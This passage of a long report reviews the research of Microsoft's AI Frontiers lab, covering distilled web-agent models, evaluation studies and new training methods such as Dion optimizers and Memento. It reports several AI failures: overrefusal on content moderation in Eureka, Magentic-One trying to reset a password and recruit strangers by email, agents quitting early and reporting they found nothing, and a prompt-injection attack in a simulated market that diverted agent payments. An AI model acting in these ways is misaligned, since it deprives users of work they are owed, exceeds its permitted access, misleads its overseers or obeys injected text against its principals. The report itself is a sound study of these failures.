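| The GPT-5.4 teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% | 79.4% |

With the same training data, the 27-billion-parameter model beat the smallest by 15 points on Online-Mind2Web. But the smallest also beat Fara-7B, a larger model from six months earlier, by 23 points, so size was not the only factor. Awadallah and colleagues had a better teacher, better data and a newer base model from Alibaba. They did not measure how much each contributed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Alibaba's model.

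The largest version also outscored OpenAI's Operator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on Online-Mind2Web, but those systems dated from 2025. The fairest comparison with the best models of its time is with its own teacher, which scored 11 points higher. Microsoft's Foundry Labs site lists the largest version's score on this benchmark as "90+%". This is probably a mistake, because the paper reports 72.3% and a score above 90% would put the model ahead of its teacher.

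All three sizes refused every request in the lab's 111-item test. This is weak evidence of how they would treat unfamiliar requests, because the researchers had trained them on reworded versions of the same items.

### Do the students only copy?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) warned early about this kind of training. They trained open models on a broad mix of other people's conversations with ChatGPT and found no gain in accuracy on any benchmark they measured, even with more data. They worried that a student model picks up its teacher's style but not its abilities. Narrow imitation worked much better. A model trained only to answer factual questions quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy.

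The lab's results answer the broad version of this objection fairly well. Orca-3 and Phi-4-reasoning improved on many tests with definite answers, where style doesn't help. The lab also did more than collect a teacher's replies. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) classes AgentInstruct as a variant of distillation but argues that its tools, refinement and filtering take it beyond the standard kind.

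The objection that these models do well mainly on tests close to their training data is harder to dismiss, especially for Fara-7B. WebTailBench's tasks came from the same pipeline as Fara-7B's training tasks, and similar checkers scored both. Fara-7B beat OpenAI's model by 13 points on WebTailBench but by only three on WebVoyager and two on DeepShop, and it lost by nine on Online-Mind2Web. It also scored only 18.8% on the imitation sites, which were kinds of website it had never trained on.

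Similarly, Orca-3 scored 9.55 on a test that Mitra and colleagues had set aside from their own pipeline, on a scale where GPT-4 gets 10. But on AlpacaEval, an outside test of following instructions, it scored less than half as much as GPT-4.

Other skills transferred better to tasks outside the training data. Phi-4-reasoning improved on Phi-4 by 30 to 60 points at planning meetings, finding short routes and finding values that make a logical formula true. Its training had included some logic puzzles but had not targeted these three tasks. Orca-3 scored 64% at answering medical questions from supplied documents, against 46% for Mistral's version, although its training for that skill had used no medical texts. When the Fara-1.5 researchers trained a model on replicas of four real websites, its success rate on the live sites rose from 73% to 83%. The replicas were deliberate copies of the test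 sites, so this result does not show that such training helps on the web in general.

A student model can outperform its teacher, though on most tests the teacher stayed ahead. Phi-4-reasoning beat its teacher, o3-mini, on Omni-MATH even before reinforcement learning. A student also has knowledge from its own pretraining, and it learns only from the teacher's answers that pass the filters. The Fara-1.5 paper treats GPT-5.4's scores as an approximate upper limit for its method, and none of the Fara-1.5 models reached it.

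This research was more of a complement to scaling than an alternative. OpenAI supplied the teacher models for Orca-3, Phi-4-reasoning and Fara, and outside companies supplied two of the three base models. If nobody built larger models, the small ones would soon have no better models to learn from. But the work suited a small lab short of computing power. Training the nine-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 took 32 processors about four days, and the result was the sort of cheap, specialised model that Microsoft AI's leaders said they wanted.

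### Use in products

Since 2024, Microsoft has offered Phi models to customers through Foundry, its cloud service for building with AI, according to the company's *Fara-7B*. It also built a related model, Phi Silica, into Windows on its Copilot+ PCs, though the lab had no obvious part in that.

Fara-7B also went onto Foundry, and developers could download it for free. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues announced in *Fara1.5* that the Fara-1.5 models were available under a permissive licence from 22 July 2026. But the researchers described both generations as experimental previews, and advised against using Fara-7B commercially without further testing.

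The Fara-1.5 paper's acknowledgements thank six members of the team behind Edge, Microsoft's browser, for "close collaboration" on improving the models. This is the best sign that Fara could end up in a product, and a browser is an obvious place for a model that operates websites. However, Microsoft does not seem to have announced that Edge or Copilot uses Fara, and the lab moved to Microsoft AI only about six weeks after the weights became public.

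## What the group found about how models and agents fail

The lab's stated aims included reliability and safety, and Kamar had complained in January 2024 that existing tests of AI were inadequate. The lab did a fair amount of useful work on these problems, first on models alone and later on agents. Most of this work was about whether a system does its job dependably, and much less was about preventing serious harm, so calling AI Frontiers a safety lab would be misleading.

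### When the same question gets different answers

In *Eureka*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared 12 leading models from six families and found that none was best at everything. They chose tasks on which about half or more of the models scored below 80%, such as locating objects in pictures or listing an author's books that meet a given condition.

They also ran some of the questions three times with the temperature at zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model's tokens are chosen. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so one would expect identical answers. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's results varied on 26% of a sample of 150 exam questions with pictures. GPT-4o's results varied on only 1.3% of them, but on 17% of geometry questions. Two of Meta's Llama models were almost perfectly consistent.

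Rounding is one likely cause. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the processors' arithmetic can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes after that may differ.

Average scores can hide changes in a model's answers to individual questions. On a test of following instructions, Gemini's average hardly moved between runs although its result changed on 14% of the items, because the gains and losses cancelled out. The same can happen when a model is updated. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.4% on the exam questions, but it got many questions wrong that the older model had got right, and about as many right that the older model had got wrong. A product that relied on the older model's correct answers could therefore work less well after the update.

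Eureka had only one safety test, which used toxic and neutral statements about groups of people. When asked to tell the two apart, the Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Llama model refused so often that Balachandran and colleagues considered them unsuitable for moderating content. The researchers acknowledged that fairness, privacy and security needed much more testing.

### Spending more computing power on each answer

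By 2025 companies were selling reasoning models, which use extra computing power on each question to write out long working before answering. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen, Langford and colleagues (2025) compared five of these models with four conventional ones on eight sets of problems. They generally ran each model five times on each problem and recorded the average, best and worst results.

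Reasoning models did better than conventional ones overall, but the size of the advantage varied widely by task. When asked to find values that make a logical formula true, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 96% of the problems, while the conventional Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13%. When asked to find the shortest route through a set of cities, o3-mini solved only 56%, and every model struggled with more than about ten cities. The researchers' explanation is that a model can easily check whether a formula comes out true, but checking that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. On questions about mazes, several reasoning models did worse than a conventional Llama model.

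Longer answers were not reliably more accurate. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy. The number of tokens also varied when a model answered the same question repeatedly, even when it was right every time. Since customers pay by the token, they can't be sure in advance what an answer will cost.

Balachandran and colleagues also tested how far repeated attempts could take an ordinary model. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

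1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and is almost certain to in 256. If the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, 256 attempts give it only a 2.5% chance. In line with this, repeated attempts raised GPT-4o's score on easy route problems from 42% to 95%, close to the score of the reasoning model o1, but hardly helped on the difficult ones.

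These figures are upper limits because the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Someone who doesn't know the answer would have many candidate routes and no easy way to pick the best.

The study modestly supports Langford's later argument, since it found that extra computing power brings smaller gains on harder problems. But it examined the computing power used for each answer, not the effect of building larger models.

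Newer models have surpassed the scores in both studies. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, answers nearly every AIME 2025 question correctly. The advice to report costs and repeat tests still holds, and the Phi-4-reasoning team also relied on repeated runs.

### A market run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents fail in a simulated market, with agents as both customers and businesses. The customers looked for Mexican food or building contractors, and the businesses competed to serve them. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

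Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's agent starts with this request and the items' average prices, but not the prices any particular business charges. It searches a directory and messages the businesses it chooses. Each business has its own agent, which answers questions and can send an order proposal with a price. The customer's agent then decides which proposal to pay for.

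The researchers measured the result for a customer by

U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a suitable purchase, which they set at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all completed purchases.

One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $10.99 on average, so V is $21.98, and her agent receives these (made-up) offers:

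| Order of reply | Price | Seating and music | Alice's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $12.50 | Both | $9.48 |
| Second | $9.00 | No music | −$9.00 |
| Third | $10.00 | Both | $11.98 |

An agent that takes the first offer leaves Alice $2.50 worse off than the best offer would. One that takes the cheapest leaves her $20.98 worse off, because the formula assigns no value to a meal without music. Real diners would presumably still value that meal somewhat. An unsuitable purchase therefore lowers the measure far more than a slightly expensive one.

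Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Claude Sonnet models and three smaller open models. When the directory returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

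When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so this was not its best performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them and still did no better. The researchers suspected that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled up the agent's context and made a poor early offer more likely.

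### Taking the first offer

Every model strongly favoured whichever business replied first. Models chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. They warned that businesses in such a market would compete on speed instead of price or quality.

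Taking the first offer may have hurt customers less than it seems. The test of reply order appears to have used the same set-up as a related test of whether agents preferred the business at the top of the list, in which the three businesses were identical. If so, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. It is still a bad habit, because an agent that never waits for a second offer can't know whether it is better. But the 10-to-30 figure measures how much a fast business gains, and is little guide to how much a customer loses.

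The problem may also be fairly easy to reduce. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, or a developer could tell the agent to collect three offers before paying. The researchers did not test either remedy.

### Dishonest businesses

The researchers then let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in text that it reads as information. One description contained a fake emergency notice telling agents not to contact competitors.

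Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to the attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly held up, though the fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. The results suggest that newer models were becoming more resistant, but a fixed set of attacks can't show how a model would fare against someone who keeps adapting them.

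### Agents that have to wait

Agents can also fail by doing too much. If someone asks an agent to watch for concert tickets, constantly reloading the page costs money without making the tickets go on sale sooner. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, where scripted events happen over ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds if it is still watching at the end.

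The group compared two ways for an agent to wait. A "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a time it chooses. A "wait_for" tool checks the page's text for changes every second and calls the model only when it finds one.

| Model and tool | Tasks completed | Median cost | Median reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 75% | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
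| GPT-4o, wait_for | 48% | $0.13 | 23 seconds |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | $0.29 | 49 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 48% | $0.01 | 60 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 49% | $0.02 | 124 seconds |

The clearest result is that wait_for costs less than sleep. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them with sleep, at $4.65 per task, and 69% with wait_for, at $0.48 per task. With sleep, it often stopped early and reported that it had checked and found nothing.

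The weaker scores overstate what the models can do, because an agent that watches until the end and never reports anything would pass the 20 tasks in which nothing happens. GPT-4o with sleep passed all 20 of these but only about a third of the other 80. wait_for did not help with every kind of task. On tasks that required opening messages or job adverts, GPT-5.4 succeeded 50% of the time with wait_for and 60% with sleep, probably because watching one page is not enough for such tasks.

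### Finding the step where a web agent went wrong

Developers can't tell from a success rate what to fix. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that record what the agent has seen and done at each stage, and gave six agents 1,800 tasks. Many tasks include decoys, such as a bag that looks right in the search results but is listed on its own page under the wrong seller.

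The group separated exploration (finding the right item) from execution (doing the right thing with it). The overall success rate is roughly the product of the success rates for the two steps.

| Agent | Exploration | Execution | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
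| OpenAI's agent, with GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Anthropic's agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

Perfect exploration would raise the success rate of Fara-7B, the lab's own model, to about 75%, whereas perfect execution would raise it only to about 47%. The model took fewer steps than the other small agents, saw less of the relevant information than any other agent and tended to commit too soon. Chung and colleagues suggested training it to gather more information before acting. The lab had already replaced Fara-7B with Fara-1.5 by the time the study appeared, so the diagnosis may not apply to the newer model.

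### Training a small model to bargain

Microsoft concluded from the marketplace study that leading models lacked "social reasoning", meaning an understanding of what each side wants and what to reveal or resist. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They argued that the friendliness that suits an assistant is a weakness when a model represents someone, because a friendly model volunteers private information and gives way at the first objection.

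The group used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model in six settings, including haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing a job offer and arranging meetings. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations before training and 78% afterwards. A single version trained for all six settings scored 0.627 on average, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2.

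This is impressive for such a small model, but it had been trained on these games and the GPT models presumably had not. Training on a broad negotiation over several issues helped in nearly all the settings. Training on one game also helped with others of similar structure, but training on a game unlike the rest helped only with that game. The newest GPT model in the main comparison is GPT-5.2, although colleagues had tested GPT-5.4 on SentinelBench that spring.

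It is less clear that everyone would benefit from such agents. When two parties haggle over a price, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves, so much of the advantage should disappear if both sides use better bargainers. Rewarding a model for good deals might also reward lying about a client's budget as much as keeping it private. Keeping it private is reasonable, but a developer would have to penalise lying separately. Hua and colleagues describe the goal as selective disclosure, which need not involve lying.

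### How much simulations can show

Most of these agent studies used invented people, shops or websites, so nobody lost money when an agent fell for a scam, and researchers could change one thing at a time. The SentinelBench comparison is convincing mainly because the model and tasks stayed the same while the waiting tool changed. A simulation can also prove that a failure is possible, which is often enough reason to fix it.

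These experiments can't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Maldaner and colleagues chose the timing of their events artificially, while real tickets and job adverts follow patterns that an agent might learn. The simulated market had no memory, so a restaurant that lied about its awards faced no bad reviews or refund claims. Real fraudsters, however, would try more than the five tricks tested. Some of these differences would make failure less common in ordinary use and others more common, so one can't just adjust the results up or down.

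Researchers also build simulations around failures they have already thought of. They discovered Magentic-One's attempts to reset a password and recruit strangers by email during ordinary capability tests that weren't designed to look for such behaviour. Records of what deployed agents did have no good substitute, and the lab published few of them.

### How large a part of the lab's work this was

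The lab's page linked to 146 publications in summer 2026. Judging by their catalogue numbers, 79 probably predate the page, so more than half the list seems to be work that members did before joining the lab. The works the lab chose to display, and its newest ones, are a better guide to its priorities than the full list.

Microsoft Research named nine examples of the lab's past work, not including Eureka. Only one of the nine, Magentic Marketplace, was mainly a study of how systems fail. Seven were models, agent software or ways to train them, and the other, Magentic-UI, was agent software with human oversight built in.

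Evaluation was more prominent among the newest items. The ten at the top of the page covered nine works, of which four were about evaluating AI and a fifth was a test environment for agents' memory. But people outside the lab did much of this work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* has 18 authors, only one of whom has a Microsoft profile on the page, and three of the other evaluation papers also have just one such author. SentinelBench is the exception, with seven of its eight authors from the lab.

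None of the nine was mainly about preventing misuse, detecting deception or keeping control of a very capable system, which is what people usually mean by AI safety. The lab did test the safety of its own products, including Fara's refusals and Magentic-UI's resistance to attack, and the marketplace study examined manipulation. This work was worthwhile but made up a small part of the lab's output, which was mostly models and agents.

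## New ways to train models: next-latent prediction, the Dion optimizers and Memento

A smaller part of the lab, mostly in New York, worked on how language models learn and remember. Langford says that next-latent prediction, one of the group's inventions, "enables extrapolation", and he describes Dion3, another of them, as an improved version of the Muon optimizer. He and colleagues from other parts of Microsoft Research also co-wrote the paper on Memento, a method that teaches a model to summarise its own reasoning.

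In Langford's view, an organisation focused only on scaling had no place for research like this. Dion3 and Memento produced good enough results that a large developer should at least have wanted to test them. Next-latent prediction is more original, but it barely improved the largest model it was tested on.

### Next-latent prediction

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it keep a running summary of what it has read. With a detective story, for example, it doesn't need to keep an up-to-date list of suspects, because it can go back to the clues when a question comes up. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers often learn shortcuts as a result, and that these shortcuts fail on unfamiliar problems.

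They wanted the summary to be in the hidden state hₜ, the list of numbers that the model's top layer produces at token t and uses to compute the probabilities of the next token. So they added a small helper network, g, which takes the hidden state and the token that comes next, and predicts the following hidden state:

ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training adjusts the model and the helper together to reduce

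loss = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + α × D(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁) + β × K

The first term is the usual pretraining error. D is the distance between the real hidden state and the predicted one, and K is the difference between the next-token probabilities those two states produce. The researchers choose the weights α and β. They can also have the helper predict several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in, and average D and K over the steps.

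A model could make D small trivially, by producing nearly the same hidden state at every token. To discourage this, training treats the real state as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction to match it.

To see why this produces a summary, suppose the hidden state gives the right probabilities for the next token, and the helper can always work out the next hidden state from the current one and that token. Then one can draw a token, compute the next hidden state, and repeat until the text ends, without looking at the earlier part. So the first hidden state must contain everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future. Teoh and colleagues call such a state a belief state.

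The proof assumes that training meets both conditions perfectly, which never happens in practice. It therefore establishes what the method pushes a model towards, but experiments are needed to measure how close a real model gets.

### What extrapolation means here

Extrapolation means handling sequences longer than any in training. For example, the task might be to follow a list of instructions that each rearrange five cups in a row, and to give the order of the cups after every instruction. A person would remember only the current order and update it each time, so someone who could do this for 12 instructions could do it for 36.

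Teoh and colleagues used a mathematical version of this task, with the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 and tested them on sequences of 36. The transformers failed on the longer sequences, with or without next-latent prediction. So did an ordinary transformer trained on sequences of 36. But when the researchers ran the helper network alone, starting from the transformer's hidden state for the first token, it was more than 95% accurate on the longer sequences. The helper network had 2.6 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.4 million.

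This is probably because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do one after another, however long the sequence. The helper does one more step for each token, which makes it a recurrent network. Recurrent networks are usually slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before, but here the transformer supplied all the hidden states at once, so the helper could train on every position in parallel.

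Langford is right that the objective enables extrapolation, but in this experiment the extrapolation came from the helper, which a model trained this way normally doesn't use to answer questions. The experiment also covers only one toy problem, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with long documents or long calculations.

### Puzzles and ordinary text

In the puzzle Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, one solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. A model that doesn't plan ahead tends to get stuck at the last equation and write a false one. The researchers also trained models on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, then repeatedly forced the models to take unexpected turns.

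For ordinary text, they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, the largest in the study, on 100 billion tokens of web pages. They mainly compared their method with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens directly.

| Test | Ordinary training | Multi-token prediction | Next-latent prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, training one step ahead | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
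| Countdown, training eight steps ahead | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Manhattan routes completed despite detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of eight language tests, two steps ahead | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Perplexity on web text, two steps ahead (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

Next-latent prediction did much better than ordinary training on the puzzles, but the rival method, when looking eight steps ahead, nearly caught up on Countdown. It did not catch up on a third puzzle, which uses a map with several arms leading out from a centre. The model has to find the path to the end of one arm, and it can choose the right first step only by working back from the destination. Next-latent prediction was the only method that solved nearly all of these puzzles at every size tested.

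Some evidence also suggests that the hidden states became more compact, as the theory predicts. On the Manhattan task, they effectively used about 53 dimensions, compared with 160 with ordinary training.

On ordinary text there was hardly any benefit. An average gain of 0.4 points is small, and Teoh and colleagues themselves call the improvements modest and inconsistent. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, got slightly worse. In terms of the prediction error in a scaling law, the change from 10.52 to 10.88 is

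log 10.88 − log 10.52 ≈ 0.03

This is the strongest objection to the method. A company that chooses its methods by extrapolating prediction-error curves would see next-latent prediction as a small step backwards. That step might be worth taking if it made larger models plan better, but we can't tell from the study whether it would.

The more immediate benefit is speed, because the helper can quickly draft several tokens for the main model to check all at once, keeping those it accepts. This made the 1.3-billion-parameter model write 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast, depending on the kind of text, compared with up to 1.75 times for multi-token prediction. Drafting is already common, however, and the researchers lacked the computing power to compare their method with newer versions, such as the one in DeepSeek-V3.

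Training the model to predict one step ahead took hardly any longer than ordinary training, so a larger test would not take much longer than a normal run of the same size. But the researchers expected a larger model to need a more powerful helper, and they had based much of the design on small experiments.

No company seems to have announced that it uses the method, but other researchers have taken it up. Teoh and colleagues point to a later paper by Kumar and Isola (2026) that used next-latent prediction to train recurrent networks. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took the lab's interest in hidden states further by feeding the previous top-layer hidden state back into the model along with each new token.

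### Muon and its cost

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. At each training step, the computer works out a matrix of proposed changes for each of them, called the gradient, and usually combines it with those from recent steps. The result is called the momentum. Adam and its variant AdamW, the standard optimizers for nearly a decade according to a blog post, Microsoft's *Dion*, then adjust each number separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole and makes it orthonormal, as in this small example:

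```
[ 8  -0.6 ]        [ 0.8  -0.6 ]
[ 6   0.8 ]   →    [ 0.6   0.8 ]
```

The columns on the left are at right angles to each other, with lengths 10 and 1. Muon keeps their directions and gives both a length of 1. Otherwise, the model would change ten times as much in the first direction as in the second. Making the lengths equal lets the model also learn from the weaker direction, which may contain something rare but useful. In most matrices the columns are not at right angles, so Muon has to find the perpendicular directions first.

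In general, any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon uses UVᵀ, which leaves out the strengths. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating a calculation called Newton–Schulz about five times:

X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round pushes the strengths towards 1, though *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that very weak directions don't get there.

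*Dion* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which Muon was nearly twice as efficient as AdamW at training a 16-billion-parameter model.

Muon is difficult to use on large models because developers split each model's matrices across many chips. With AdamW, each chip can update its own piece without the others. Muon needs the whole matrix, so the chips must either send their pieces to one another or all repeat the same calculation. The amount of calculation also grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

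Ahn and colleagues estimated that Muon would have added 278 days to the training of Llama 3 405B, a very large model from Meta. Orthonormalizing one of its biggest matrices takes a chip about a second. Each group of chips would have had about 24 of them to do at every step, and training took about a million steps, for a total of 24 million seconds.

This estimate assumes that the chips wastefully repeat each other's work, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, say this was possible partly because Kimi's design keeps most of the matrices small, and partly because the way the work was divided happened to suit Muon.

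### Dion and error feedback

Dion reduces the cost by working on only the strongest directions of the matrix. Each step goes roughly as follows:

1. Add the new gradient G to the momentum M to get B = M + G.
2. Multiply B by a thin matrix Q, kept from the previous step, and make the result orthonormal. Call it P.
3. Compute R = BᵀP, so that PRᵀ is an approximation of B.
4. Scale the columns of R to length 1 to get the new Q, and change the model's parameters in proportion to PQᵀ.
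5. Set the momentum to B − (1 − μ)PRᵀ, where μ is typically 0.95.

P and Q have only r columns, and r can be much smaller than the width of the full matrix. The chips can compute P and Q in pieces without any chip assembling the full matrix. For a square matrix with r set to a sixteenth of its width, chips working on different training data exchange an eighth as many numbers as they would with Muon or AdamW.

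The fifth step is error feedback. If Dion used only one direction in the example above, it would update the model along the direction with strength 10. The momentum in that direction would then shrink to 9.5, while the unused direction would stay at 1 instead of shrinking too. Momentum in the unused directions therefore builds up until it is strong enough to use. When Ahn and colleagues removed this step, the model learned much less well as r fell from half the width to a quarter.

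The researchers tested Dion on models of up to 3 billion parameters. At that size, it roughly matched Muon when its rank, r, was half or a quarter of the model's width, and came close at a sixteenth. Lowering r hurt smaller models more, which suggested that the method would suit large models best.

They also reported that Dion reached a given level of error faster than Muon, and two to three times as fast as AdamW. However, they used r equal to the full width, which gives up most of the savings. The result shows that Dion's way of orthonormalizing a matrix works well, perhaps because it is more accurate than Newton–Schulz, but not that Dion beats Muon when r is small enough to keep those savings.

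### Dion2 and Dion3

*Dion2* (2025) replaced Dion's approximation with a much simpler method. It picks a fraction of the matrix's rows, such as those with the largest entries, makes only those rows orthonormal and updates only the matching rows of the model. Ho and Ahn presented the method as work from the New York lab in a Microsoft Research Forum talk, also called *Dion2*.

The optimizer ignores most of the matrix at each step, but error feedback lets the skipped parts build up until they are updated. Suppose one row receives a gradient of 1 at every step and another receives 0.1, and the optimizer picks one row at a time. With ordinary momentum and μ = 0.95, the first row's momentum settles at 20 and the second's at 2, so the second row is never picked. With error feedback, the second row's momentum doesn't decay between updates, so it grows by 0.1 a step and reaches 20 after 200 steps,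 when the row is updated.

Results from Trion, another group's optimizer, had already suggested that a careful approximation was unnecessary. According to Amsel and colleagues, Trion chose directions by a cruder method than Dion and performed better.

Dion3, from August 2026, combines the row selection with three ways of speeding up Muon:

- It runs most of the Newton–Schulz calculation on the smaller matrix XXᵀ. This gives the same answer with less arithmetic, especially when X is much longer than it is wide.
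- XXᵀ is symmetric, so new software for the chips computes half of it and copies the rest.
- The chips exchange all the matrices of the same shape together instead of in many small batches.

For a 7-billion-parameter model on four chips, Muon's update took 26 times as long as AdamW's. Dion3, updating a quarter of the rows at a time, took only four times as long as AdamW. Most of the reduction came from row selection.

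Surprisingly, the models also learned slightly better. Amsel and colleagues compared Dion3 with NorMuon, an improved form of Muon that also evens out the changes between rows.

| Parameters | Error with NorMuon | Error with Dion3 | Accuracy on 12 tests, NorMuon | Accuracy on 12 tests, Dion3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 2.269 | 2.257 | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| 4 billion | 2.243 | 2.232 | 55.2% | 54.9% |
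| 7 billion | 2.220 | 2.206 | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| 14 billion | 2.189 | 2.162 | 57.4% | 58.1% |

The improvement at 14 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, is encouraging but tentative. They trained every model in the table on only 10 billion tokens. For the largest, that is less than one token per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is about 20. They also tuned the learning rate (the size of each change) on a 1-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger ones, so NorMuon may not have been at its best. Dion3's error was about 0.01 lower in the 1-billion-parameter test, which is more reliable because they trained on 100 billion tokens and tuned both methods.

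The first version of Dion3 did worse than Muon because selecting rows made the software round numbers several times instead of once. The researchers wrote special code to fix this. If they hadn't found the cause, they might have concluded that the idea didn't work.

### How much Dion3 could save

The strongest objection to Dion3 is that the optimizer takes up only a small part of training. Amsel and colleagues estimate that it accounts for between 1% and 17% of the time in models trained with Muon. If the optimizer takes a share q of the time and becomes k times as fast, the saving is

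q × (1 − 1/k)

With k = 6, this comes to 14% of the total at the top of the range but less than 1% at the bottom. A developer that has arranged its training around Muon, as Moonshot did, would probably be near the bottom. For other developers, the larger benefit would be making Muon practical without redesigning the model.

But the first two speed-ups in the list make the update at least 1.5 times as fast without changing what the model learns, apart from tiny rounding differences. A manager worried about ruining an expensive run has little reason to refuse them. If Microsoft AI trained its models with Muon (it may not have), these changes would have been easy to adopt first. Row selection is riskier because it is a new training rule.

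Outsiders have adopted Muon more than Dion. The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 were both trained with Muon, but no company seems to have said that it trained a large model with any version of Dion. NVIDIA supports Dion and Dion2 in NeMo AutoModel, its software for training models, so others can easily try them. This support is significant but may not be an entirely independent endorsement, since Kwangjun Ahn, first author on the original Dion paper, had moved to NVIDIA by August 2026.

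### Memento

Reasoning models keep every token of their long reasoning in memory so that they can refer back to it. This record, called the KV cache, can take up several gigabytes for one difficult problem, which limits how many users' requests a chip can handle at once. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause periodically, write a short summary of the latest block of reasoning and continue from the summary. The software deletes each block from memory after the model summarizes it.

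The researchers started with 228,000 existing examples of reasoning. A version of GPT-5 scored each gap between sentences as a place to cut, from 0 in the middle of a calculation to 3 at a change of approach, and an ordinary algorithm chose the best set of cuts. GPT-5 then wrote the summaries and graded them. Only 28% were good enough at first, but feedback and revision raised this to 92%.

One example was a problem about the chance that two basketball teams would be tied after six games. The first summary stated that the solution defined a probability and proposed a method for calculating it. This would give a human reader the gist, but it lacked the details needed to finish the calculation. The revised version gave the starting value, the target and the formula for going from one game to the next.

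Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to write blocks and summaries while it could still attend to all the earlier text. In the second, each block was removed from the model's context once its summary was complete, so the model had to learn to include in the summary whatever it would need later. This used only 31,000 of the examples and started from models that were already trained, so it took far less compute than pretraining.

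The table gives results on the 2026 AIME contest. The middle column of scores is for models that received the same extra training without the summaries.

| Model | Original | Extra training only | Memento | Peak memory, original | Peak memory, Memento |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
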